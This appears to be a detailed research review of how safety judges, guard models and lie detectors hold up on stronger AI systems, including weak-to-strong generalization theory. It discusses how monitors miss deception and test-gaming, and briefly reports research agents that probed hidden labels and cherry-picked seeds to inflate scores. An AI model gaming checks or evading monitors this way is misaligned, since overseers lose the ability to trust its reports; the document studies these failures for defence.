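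Some of the stalling isn't caused by the change of system. Judges trained on the DeepSeek model's data also gained little from extra answers when they scored that same model. In another test, a judge with only one billion parameters scored the model that had supplied its data, and accuracy peaked at 37.0% with 16 answers, then slipped to 36.3% with 64. Choosing the answer with the highest of many imperfect scores causes errors even on a familiar system, as it does with critics.

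*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven judges that score solutions step by step on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from two families. All the judges had been trained on other models' solutions. When three of them, trained on solutions by Mistral and DeepSeek models, guided Llama-3.1-8B's search, the results were worse than a majority vote among the model's own answers. Judges from the Skywork and Qwen projects worked well on the same model.

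A capability gap is a poor explanation for those three failures. With one answer per problem, Llama-3.1-8B solves 49.8% of the 500 problems, not far above the DeepSeek model's 42.8% on the full benchmark. Besides, the successful judges were scoring an unfamiliar system too.

Liu and colleagues point to the quality of the training data and to the language models the judges were built on. The Qwen judges' developers had used a language model to remove wrong steps labelled "correct", which made high scores more trustworthy. Choosing the answer that the Qwen 7B judge scored highest was about as accurate as taking a majority vote without the judge (87.4–87.8% against 87.6%). Doing the same with the Skywork 7B judge was less accurate than a majority vote (83.0–85.8% against 86.8%).

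Judges also picked up preferences about length from their training data. The DeepSeek model's solutions averaged 333 tokens, and the Mistral model's averaged 237. When judges trained on each set guided the same model, it wrote nearly twice as much under the judge trained on the longer solutions. In one example, the judge trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short answers that were wrong. A newer system that writes longer solutions could therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to its ability.

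The most encouraging result is that a judge with 7 billion parameters successfully guided a model with 72 billion. The researchers also report the best result they found for each size of Qwen2.5 model:

| Model size | Single answer | Majority vote | Best judge-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

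The gain over a single answer shrinks from 45 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest, but the largest model also had far fewer mistakes to correct. The best method removed about 65% of the smallest model's mistakes and 49% of the largest model's. That loss is moderate, and the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of capability, because the model family, problems and format stayed the same. The judge may not be the cause of the loss. The problems that a large model gets wrong are probably harder to judge, and the researchers chose the best search method separately for each model.

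### Guard models on reasoning traces

A guard model is a judge that flags unsafe text. Most guards learned from prompts and finished answers, but many newer language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the answer is a refusal.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the effect of this format on its own. The study used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and versions of both that other developers had edited to stop them refusing. Each model wrote a trace and an answer to the same prompts, producing 5,000 examples in all. Three larger language models then decided by majority vote which traces and answers were unsafe.

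Eighteen guards had an average F1 of 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe items that a guard flags) with precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe). The same models wrote both the answers and the traces, and the unsafe share was almost the same, at 45% of answers and 46% of traces, so the difference of about four points is due to format, not capability.

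The loss varied widely between guards. WildGuard's F1 fell from 69.9 on answers to 59.6 on traces, but YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces, fell only from 86.1 to 84.3. Its F1 on traces dropped to 38.9 when the prompt was in a code such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher. Format and capability are linked here, because a model has to decode a harmful request before it can carry it out.

*ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss with commercial models. On average, six older guards scored 24 F1 points lower on Claude Sonnet 3.7's traces than on its answers. The drop was 16 points for Grok-3 and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length doesn't explain Claude's result, because half its traces had 182 tokens or fewer, and even among the shortest ones the guards caught only 4–36% of the unsafe traces. According to Li and colleagues, Claude often presented a harmful request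 as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping content that someone could misuse.

The researchers also trained their own guard, ReasoningShield, on 7,000 traces from four open models. They tested it on new traces from those models and on traces from four commercial models not in its training data. The larger version, with three billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 91.8 on the open models and 81.4 on the commercial ones.

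Moving to more capable systems may explain only part of that ten-point loss, because the commercial models' traces were apparently harder to judge in general. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which followed the same instructions but had no special training on these traces, also did worse on the commercial models. GPT-4o fell from 87.8 to 80.2, and Qwen2.5-72B from 89.0 to 82.5. The general difficulty of the traces could therefore account for about seven of the ten points.

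Splitting the results by the source of the questions shows where unfamiliar systems hurt most. Each cell gives F1 on the open models, then on the commercial ones:

| Source of questions | In ReasoningShield's training data? | ReasoningShield | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Yes | 94.5 → 86.7 | 87.5 → 79.7 | 90.9 → 83.3 |
| SALAD-Bench | Yes | 94.0 → 84.8 | 87.8 → 83.7 | 90.1 → 85.5 |
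| JailbreakBench | No | 92.3 → 76.2 | 90.1 → 77.3 | 91.9 → 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | No | 90.4 → 64.6 | 89.4 → 73.2 | 86.4 → 75.4 |

On AIR-Bench, all three judges' scores fell by almost exactly the same amount. On the two unfamiliar sources, ReasoningShield still scored highest when judging familiar models, but it scored below both general models when judging unfamiliar ones.

ReasoningShield's score fell far more when both the models and the questions changed than when only one did. It scored 94.5 on open models' outputs for AIR-Bench questions. Its score was 8 points lower with commercial models, 4 lower with BeaverTails questions, and 30 lower with both. GPT-4o's score fell 14 points when both changed. Developers usually give a more capable system new kinds of task as well, so tests that change one thing at a time could make an old judge look safer than it is.

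The whole test set has only 2,200 traces, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The commercial models also differed from the open ones in family and writing style, so these figures don't show how much of the remaining loss came from greater capability.

### Guard models on agents' actions

To judge an agent, a guard has to read a whole run of commands, file edits and tool outputs, because steps that each look harmless can together leak private data.

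The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained the guards in *AgentDoG* (2026) on synthetic runs. Language models wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, following a plan that specified where the danger would appear and whether the agent would fall for it. The plans combined 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm, and drew on a library of about 10,000 tools. The laboratory's benchmark has 500 runs that use entirely different tools. This tests whether the guards work on runs with new tools, but the same process produced both sets of runs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the guards would judge real agents.

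In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the AgentDoG guards and many others on runs by real agents. They gave hazardous tasks to OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, and ran it with four models. To train their own guards, they searched recent research for new kinds of attack, turned these into tasks, had OpenClaw attempt them, and labelled each run as a whole. They kept the test tasks out of this process.

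The table shows recall, with the share of safe runs that each guard wrongly flagged in brackets:

| Guard | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% (6%) | 1% (0%) | 7% (0%) | 3% (0%) |
| AgentDoG, Llama version | 59% (21%) | 59% (16%) | 82% (37%) | 64% (14%) |
| BraveGuard, Llama Guard version | 93% (47%) | 83% (17%) | 91% (47%) | 91% (19%) |
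| GPT-5.4, with no special training | 85% (57%) | 83% (50%) | 88% (63%) | 86% (53%) |

The false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 that Feng and colleagues report, which are consistent with 263 runs for each model. F1 alone would be misleading because about 93% of Gemini's runs were unsafe. A guard that flagged every run would have an F1 of 96, higher than any guard in the test.

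Llama Guard 3 was trained on conversations, and it missed at least 93% of the unsafe runs from each of the four models. It did as badly on Qwen3-235B, probably the least capable of the four, as on GPT-5.5, which suggests that the main problem was the difference in format between conversations and runs. Training on whole runs largely solved this, and the BraveGuard version of Llama Guard, which was trained that way, caught 83–93% of unsafe runs.

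AgentDoG's recall on unsafe runs differed by 23 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which is too much to be chance with about 200 unsafe runs from each. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge with no special training, showed a similar pattern, catching 53% of GPT-5.5's unsafe runs, 56% of Claude's own, 78% of Gemini's and 66% of Qwen's. Gemini's unsafe runs were probably easier to recognise. If capability were the main cause, Qwen's should have been the easiest.

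False alarm rates can also differ between systems. BraveGuard wrongly flagged 32 of GPT-5.5's 68 safe runs, compared with 13 of Claude's 76. Its recall was also higher on GPT-5.5, so it was more likely to flag a GPT-5.5 run whether or not the run was harmful. A team that looked only at recall would think the guard worked better on GPT-5.5. A threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms on an old system may therefore give far too many on a new one, or miss more harmful runs.

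The four models come from four developers, so they differ in family and style as well as capability. It would be better to train a guard on runs by a small model and test it on larger models from the same family, with the same tasks and agent program. Feng and colleagues used OpenClaw for both training and testing, so their results don't show how their guards would do with another agent program.

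### A familiar system and a new kind of behaviour

Training a judge on the new system's own behaviour removes the mismatch between systems, but the judge may still fail on kinds of behaviour missing from its training. Anthropic's lie-detector study of August 2026 found this in detectors trained on lies the models themselves had told. It measured the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, which is 0.50 for guessing.

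This training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie that were in the training data, but AUROC on new types stayed at 0.70 to 0.75. The detectors had on-policy data in both cases, so the remaining gap came from the new types of lie rather than from a change of system. Results on AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark for models that watch for misbehaviour, were similar. Fine-tuning a monitor on known kinds of misbehaviour did not make it reliable on unfamiliar ones.

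A detector trained on the stronger coding agent's own attempts to make tests pass could become very good at spotting changed settings. It could still miss the agent using a password it had found if none of those attempts involved a password.

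## Can a strong model learn the right rule from a weak labeller?

Even when a developer records the stronger system's own behaviour, the weaker labeller may label it wrongly. For example, it might approve every changed setting because the tests pass. A strong model trained on those labels might copy the mistake. It might also do better than the labeller, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. This could happen because the strong model was trained on a lot of text about software, and may need the labels only to learn what to report from among the things it can already recognise.

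### How the experiments measure success

In the standard design, from Burns and colleagues, a small model labels the training data and a large pretrained model, the student, learns from those labels. The researchers also train another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved with a perfect labeller.

Performance gap recovered is then

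PGR = (student's score − labeller's score) / (ceiling − labeller's score).

A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its labeller, and 100% means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a newer vision model. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the student was right 64.2% of the time. The student's ceiling, its accuracy when trained on correct labels, was 74.9%. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42%. A less capable student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 58%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

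PGR is most misleading when the gap between the labeller and the ceiling is tiny. Suppose the labeller scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.2% and the student scores 71.0%. The PGR is 1.0/0.2, or 500%, although the student gained only one point. With 1,000 test questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the measured ceiling were 69.8% instead, the same student's PGR would be −500%.

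### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | About 50% when a GPT-2-level model labelled for GPT-4 | A "confidence loss" raised it to nearly 80% |
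| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest labellers, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each labelling for the next larger one, helped large students most |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10–20 points |

The confidence loss lets the student keep an answer that the labeller disagrees with. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. With the confidence loss, the target becomes

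(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the labeller gives a 0.2 probability that an action is harmful, but the student has answered "harmful". The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training no longer pushes the student to change its answer. For the widest gap between labeller and student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for small students.

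The method would be harder to use on safety data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so they could set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded to 1. Harmful actions usually make up much less than half of the data, and a developer would have to estimate their share from the weak labels. If the labeller misses a whole type of harm, that estimate will be too low.

Predicting preferences is the task closest to safety labelling, and it had the worst results. The extra training on conversations could raise its PGR to 30–40%, but only if the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, which they needed correct labels to find. Stopping early helped because the students gradually learned their labellers' mistakes. When the gap between student and labeller was wide, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once.

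Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not continue, because a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human labeller would say. Their students had no comparable practice at imitating a small model. Their language students may also have had an unfair advantage, since the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the test questions. The image experiment avoids that problem because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures.

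### Why a student can beat its labeller

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must do at least as well as its labeller. Their theorem is about predicting a number, such as a harm score, and measures error as the average squared difference from the true score. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the labeller's. Then

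student's error ≤ labeller's error − misfit.

The student therefore improves by at least as much as it fails to fit the labels. The labeller can follow any rule at all, but the theorem makes four assumptions about the rest:

- The student can choose from a convex set of rules, meaning that the average of any two rules in the set, however weighted, is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
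- The true rule is in that set.
- The student finds the rule in the set that fits the weak labels best.
- All the errors are averages over the same distribution of inputs.

The proof is geometric. It treats each rule as a point and measures error by squared distance. The labeller's rule may lie outside the student's set, and training moves the student to the point in the set nearest to that rule. The true rule is elsewhere in the set. The lines from the student's point to the labeller's and to the true one meet at an angle of at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, the student could get closer to the labeller by moving slightly towards the truth, so it would not have been at the nearest point. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the result.

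Suppose two equally common ways of editing a test are both harmful, with a true score of 1. The labeller scores one of them 1.0 and the other 0.4, because the second uses a command it doesn't recognise. The student represents the two as the same action, so it fits the labels best by scoring both 0.7. The labeller's error is (0² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.18. The misfit between the student and the labeller is 0.3² = 0.09, and so is the student's error. The student's error is half the labeller's because it can't reproduce the difference between the two scores.

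If the labeller had instead scored both actions at about 0.58, its error would again have been 0.18, but the student could have matched the labels exactly. The misfit would have been zero, and the student would have inherited all of that error.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, and found that the gain was usually close to the misfit, though not exactly equal to it. For one set of molecules, the labeller's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error because it can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. A second version of their theorem allows for limited data and a true rule slightly outside the student's set by adding error terms, which evidently mattered here. The theorem doesn't cover classification, so it doesn't apply directly to safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

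A more capable student does not always improve more on its labeller. A student that can learn more flexible rules is more likely to be able to learn the true one, but it can also reproduce more of the labeller's mistakes. Charikar and colleagues argue that a model's strength in this setting depends on the quality of its representation, not its size. When they gave both models little data from which to learn a representation, the smaller labeller learned a better one than the larger student, and the student then did worse than the labeller.

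Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, updated the theory in November. For a student that finds the best fit among linear rules, they separate its error exactly:

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the labeller's error it can represent.

In one example, weak labellers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the labellers' largest error. Choosing the most accurate labeller may therefore be a mistake if a less accurate one makes errors the student would filter out.

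They also prove that unlabelled data can't always reveal which case applies. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and students but different true rules. In the first, the trained student has a higher error than the labeller (4.25 compared with 3.25). In the second, it has a lower error (8.25 compared with 11.25). A developer who has only the weak labels can't tell which world they are in. Correct labels can show which case applies, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the student's representation.

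Some explanations don't depend on the student's limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier theories attribute the gain to the student's greater capacity, to stronger regularisation (pressure towards simpler rules), or to stopping training early. It also studies a student that can learn the same class of rules as its teacher and is trained to convergence, and how much the number of weakly labelled inputs matters.

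### What automated researchers achieved

In April 2026, the PGR on a preference task rose far above the 2023 level. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The labeller, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

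Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

That score is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team disqualified the cheating entries.

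A better test is whether a method works on a task it wasn't developed for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how well the two best methods judged mathematical answers and computer code. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the score of the methods people had tuned. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. According to the full report, this second method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

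The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and its data on which answers people found helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that this was the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student, in several ways, which answer is better, and combine its replies into a probability.
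2. Estimate how often the labeller is wrong on examples of each kind, using signs such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the labeller prefers answer B and is right 70% of the time. If the student gives answer A a probability of 0.90, the corrected probability for A is (0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79, which overturns the label. If the student gives A only 0.55, the corrected probability is 0.34, so the label stands. In the production trial, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues allowed the student only a one-token answer with no reasoning first, and they suspect this was too crude a way to get its judgments.

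This is much stronger evidence that a student can learn preferences from a poor labeller than the 2023 results were. But the agents could search so effectively only because every attempt was scored against correct labels. When no labeller can judge a behaviour, there is no such score, so a developer would have to use a method that worked on other tasks and hope that it transferred. The production trial suggests that it might not, although that was a single, early attempt.

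### Errors the labeller cannot see

The kind of mistakes a labeller makes can matter more than the number. If a labeller wrongly passes 30% of changed settings at random, most of its labels for that action are still right, and a student that recognises the changes as the same action can learn to flag all of them. But if the labeller passes every changed setting because all the tests succeeded, the rule "safe if the tests pass" fits the labels perfectly, and the labels give the student no evidence for a different rule. Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students generalised better when the labeller's errors were harder to imitate.

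In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where a student model makes mistakes when it has a second goal that conflicts with the weak model's labels. These labels indicated which of two answers was less harmful. In one version, the student also earned a reward for preferring the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. In another, it also trained on 4,000 examples that favoured helpful answers.

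The researchers then found the test examples that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75 but the weak labeller did not. The student had the ability to avoid the mistakes this score counts, and the labeller would have trouble noticing them. In the reward-modelling tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, with some above 0.5, and they rose as the capability gap widened.

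A positive score doesn't by itself show that a student is targeting its labeller's blind spots, meaning the examples that the student can judge correctly and the labeller can't. If these examples made up 30% of the test and the conflict made correct answers wrong at random, the score would still be about 0.3. Their share also grows as the student gets stronger relative to its labeller. Yang and colleagues checked this for one labeller and found that the score grew faster than the share. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

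A simpler explanation is that when the weak labeller is unsure, its labels are near 0.5 or often wrong, so they do little to teach the student the right answer. A competing goal would then override the labels in those cases first, whether or not the student represented what the labeller knows. This would also fit the paper's finding that the problem persisted when the student trained only on labels that were both correct and confident. That filtering removed the wrong labels, but it also left the student with no labels for cases the labeller found difficult.

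Students without a conflicting goal showed a similar pattern when compared with students trained on correct labels, but the researchers say they could not distinguish deception from the ordinary effect of learning from wrong labels. Deception scores fell somewhat when the weak model first trained a medium-sized model, which then labelled for the strong one.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for a warning sign of such errors. They trained Llama models with four combinations of supervised and reinforcement learning, on two datasets about harmlessness. For each, they calculated the share of the strong model's mistakes that it made confidently while the weak model was unsure. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% and rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case).

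Osooli and colleagues call this finding exploratory because it rests on only eight settings. The correlation also follows partly from how the measure is defined, since a model whose confidence stays near 50% can't make many confident mistakes. And variance doesn't fully explain the results. On one dataset, the combination with the highest variance had a share of 7.3%, while another with lower variance had 16.2%. The two differed in how the weak model had been trained, so the labeller's training seems to affect where the blind spots are.

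Checking the labels most likely to be wrong is a more direct remedy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) considers a cheap labeller that plausible falsehoods can fool. Training on its preferences would reward a model for lying convincingly. To prevent this, the researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise lies. Answers it flags go to an expensive, more reliable labeller, and the rest to the cheap one.

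The detector was set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. A larger model can represent the detector's mistakes more accurately and exploit them better, so this outcome was uncertain in advance. But larger models also represented honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, which made the detector more precise.

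Even 14% is far above the 1% of lies that the detector missed in the training data, presumably because training favours the lies that get past it. The result doesn't show that a strong model can learn honesty from a fooled labeller alone, since the detector first needed correct labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their setting as somewhat contrived, because a monitor that read the conversations could easily spot the lies. The detector also wrongly flagged many more honest answers when its training data came from a different source.

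### The labeller and the student see the same inputs

Nearly all the later experiments, like those from 2023, test the student on the kind of input that the weak model labelled. The misfit theorem uses a single distribution throughout, and Osooli and colleagues define the strong model's risk as its average error on the weak model's responses. The automated researchers' tests are a partial exception because they included questions from other datasets, but these were ready-made questions and answers rather than the actions of a more capable system.

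PGR can therefore be high even if the student has learned nothing about the stronger system's new behaviour. Suppose a labeller is right on 80% of the weaker coding agent's attempts, a student is right on 92%, and the ceiling is 95%. The PGR is then 80%. If the student wrongly passes every attempt that changes the setting, this mistake accounts for only 0.1 points of its 8-point error, because the weaker agent changes the setting once in 1,000 attempts. Correcting the mistake would raise the PGR by less than one point. On the stronger agent's attempts, the same mistake would lower the student's accuracy by 20 points.

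## When does learning reach behaviour that no label covers?

A judge trained on 1,000 of the weaker coding agent's attempts learns from about 200 edited tests and perhaps one changed setting. Whether it flags the stronger agent's changed settings depends mostly on what it learned from the edited tests. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must do well on inputs that have no labels. Doing well on such inputs is called coverage expansion, and the paper analyses it separately from the correction of wrong labels.

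### A labeller that knows two words

In one example, a labeller marks a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. Otherwise it gives no label, so it covers only 6% of reviews.

The researchers trained two linear classifiers as students on these labels. One used only word counts, while the other used representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that gives similar representations to texts with similar meanings.

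| Accuracy | Word counts | Pretrained representations |
|---|---|---|
| Covered negative reviews | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Covered positive reviews | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Uncovered negative reviews | 100% | 85.8% |
| Uncovered positive reviews | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | 50.1% | 81.8% |
| All reviews, after training on correct labels | 84.9% | 89.4% |

The word-count student was exactly as accurate as its labeller on covered reviews, but it learned nothing about the uncovered ones and classified them all as negative. Although word counts contain enough information for 84.9% accuracy, the student needed only two words to fit the labels perfectly, so training did not push it to use any others.

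The example is easier than the safety problem in one respect. The uncovered reviews differed from the covered ones only in how often they used two words, not in how capable their writers were.

### A bound on errors without labels

The theory gives each input a neighbourhood, a set of inputs that count as close to it, such as its paraphrases. It also requires two conditions.

One condition is average-case robustness, which means that the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. Similar earlier theories mostly required every input to get the same answer as all its neighbours, which is hard for a real network to achieve. The average version allows exceptions. If the student's answers for a random input and a random neighbour differ 1% of the time, at most 10% of inputs can get a different answer from more than a tenth of their neighbours.

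The other condition, expansion, applies to any set of uncovered inputs that the student might get wrong and that makes up more than a share q of the uncovered inputs in its true class. If the set's share is u, its neighbours must make up more than c × u of the correctly labelled inputs in that class, for some positive number c. For the average-case result, this must still hold after ignoring a small fraction of the links between neighbours.

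Suppose a student wrongly passes some harmful actions that have no labels. If it is robust, it also passes most of their neighbours. By expansion, some of those neighbours have the correct label "harmful", so the student disagrees with the labels there, and a developer can count those disagreements. A student that fits the labels well therefore can't be making many mistakes out of sight. In its simplest form, the bound for each true class is

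error on uncovered inputs ≤ non-robust share + max(q, disagreement / [c × (1 − label error)]).

"Disagreement" is how often the student differs from the labels on covered inputs. Suppose disagreement is 5%, 10% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.5, q is 2%, and the student is not robust on 3% of uncovered inputs. The bound is then 3% + 11% = 14%. If c were 0.05, the bound would exceed 100% and be useless.

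Lang and colleagues estimated c for the film reviews by having language models paraphrase them with and without the two words. Using these estimates, the simple bound on the error rate is 84% for uncovered negative reviews and 58% for uncovered positive ones. A tighter bound, which also assumes that uncovered inputs have enough neighbours with wrong labels, is 37% and 33%. The highest error rates in five training runs were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

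Those bounds aren't full guarantees, because they leave out the non-robust share. Finding the set with the worst expansion is also intractable, so the researchers looked only at the mistakes of five trained students and may have overestimated c. They used a classifier trained on correct labels to check that paraphrases kept their true class. A safety team would have no such classifier for a new system's behaviour and would need to label some of that behaviour itself.

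### Two rules that fit the same labels

Labels on edited tests are consistent with both "do not touch test files" and "do not make the check pass without fixing the fault", but only the second rule also covers changing a setting to make the check pass.

Like the word-count student, the test-file rule fits the labels but fails wherever its one cue is absent. The theory rules it out only if changed settings are neighbours of edited tests and the trained judge treats those neighbours alike. This is plausible in a pretrained model's representation. Much writing about software describes both skipping a test and disabling the whole test run as ways to cheat, so the model may represent them similarly.

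However, if closeness means similar text, the closest example to the changed setting is probably an honest correction to the same settings file, labelled "safe". A judge that was robust in this sense would pass the cheat because it resembles the correction.

A developer can discourage the test-file rule without any example of a changed setting. Suppose they add 20 attempts in which the test itself was faulty and the agent honestly corrected it. The test-file rule gets all 20 wrong, and the rule about faults gets them right. Examples like these probably take little effort to write, but they help only with false cues that the developer has thought of.

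Expansion is the condition most likely to fail for a new capability. If a new kind of harm has no labelled neighbours in its own class, c is zero and the theory gives no bound. The stronger agent's misuse of a password may be such a case. The closest recorded actions are the 500 times the weaker agent opened the same file, all labelled "no harm followed". They don't count towards expansion because their true class is different, and a robust judge would extend their label to the misuse. The theory also assumes that each input has one correct label, but the outcome labels for the two braking cars depended on which car was driving.

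Even when expansion holds, the bound applies only to the average over inputs, so it gives little protection against a system that is trained against the judge and finds the inputs where the judge is wrong.

### Why worst-case theorems are gloomier

Theorems in offline reinforcement learning often state that nothing can be learned about unseen actions. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) builds its lower bound from pairs of worlds that differ only in the final rewards of two actions that never appear in the data.

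In a simplified version, the learner has to choose between two actions, x and y. In one world, x has a reward of 1 and y has a reward of 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Both worlds produce the same data, so any algorithm chooses x with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them. The argument assumes that the learner can't try either action first and that nothing in the data is related to their rewards.

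*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a more general result. If the recorded policy misses part of what every optimal policy does, the learner's shortfall includes a constant determined by the rewards in the missing part.

These results are compatible with coverage expansion because the two allow different possibilities. Under the lower bound, changing the setting could be either harmful or harmless. If changed settings are close to edited tests, and close actions of this kind have the same label, changing the setting cannot be harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the general point that a model can generalise to a new distribution only if that distribution is related in some way to the training environments.

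The old record can't show whether the assumption is true, because the record would be the same either way. A developer who uses coverage expansion is therefore relying on a belief about which actions are alike, and can test it only with labels for some of the new actions.

Some kinds of structure are also too weak for long tasks. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, describes a setting in which values depend on d features and the data cover all of them, which is typically enough for supervised learning. The number of samples needed can still grow as (d/2)^H, where H is the number of steps. With ten features and ten steps, that is about ten million samples, up to a constant factor. A classifier that judges one action at a time has H = 1, so it avoids this growth.

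### When the labeller is on unfamiliar ground

A developer could have an old judge label the new system's behaviour and train a stronger judge on the results. Every new action would then have a label, but the old judge would be labelling behaviour outside its own training data.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak models on correctly labelled data from one distribution, had them label data from another, and trained a strong student on those labels. They tested the student on data from the same distribution as its training data. In one experiment, the weak model was AlexNet, which learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 types of corruption. With plain training, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types.

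Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models, usually three that differ only in their random seed:

1. Train the student on the inputs where all the weak models agree, giving each model equal weight.
2. Move to the full data, where the label for each input is a weighted average of the weak models' predictions.
3. Alternately update the student and the weights to bring its predictions closer to the combined labels.

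Although the student had no correct labels, it usually ended up giving the most weight to the best weak model. Choosing between weak models mattered more on unfamiliar data, where their accuracy varied much more than on familiar data.

On three image datasets in which the camera location, the hospital or the time changed, average accuracy was 45.6% for the weak models, 46.8% for a plainly trained student and about 52% for RAVEN. Students trained on correct labels scored over 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 1.8% to 16.1%, which still left most of the gap.

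In the test closest to safety, weak models trained on helpfulness preferences labelled harmlessness preferences. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on those labels. GPT-4o preferred its answers 61.4% of the time with plain training and 64.0% with RAVEN, compared with 67.0% when the model was trained on correct labels instead. RAVEN raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 22% to 59%.

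Plain training had a PGR of 23% when the weak models had learned from harmlessness data, so the shift seems to have done little damage. But the test with the shift used three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage.

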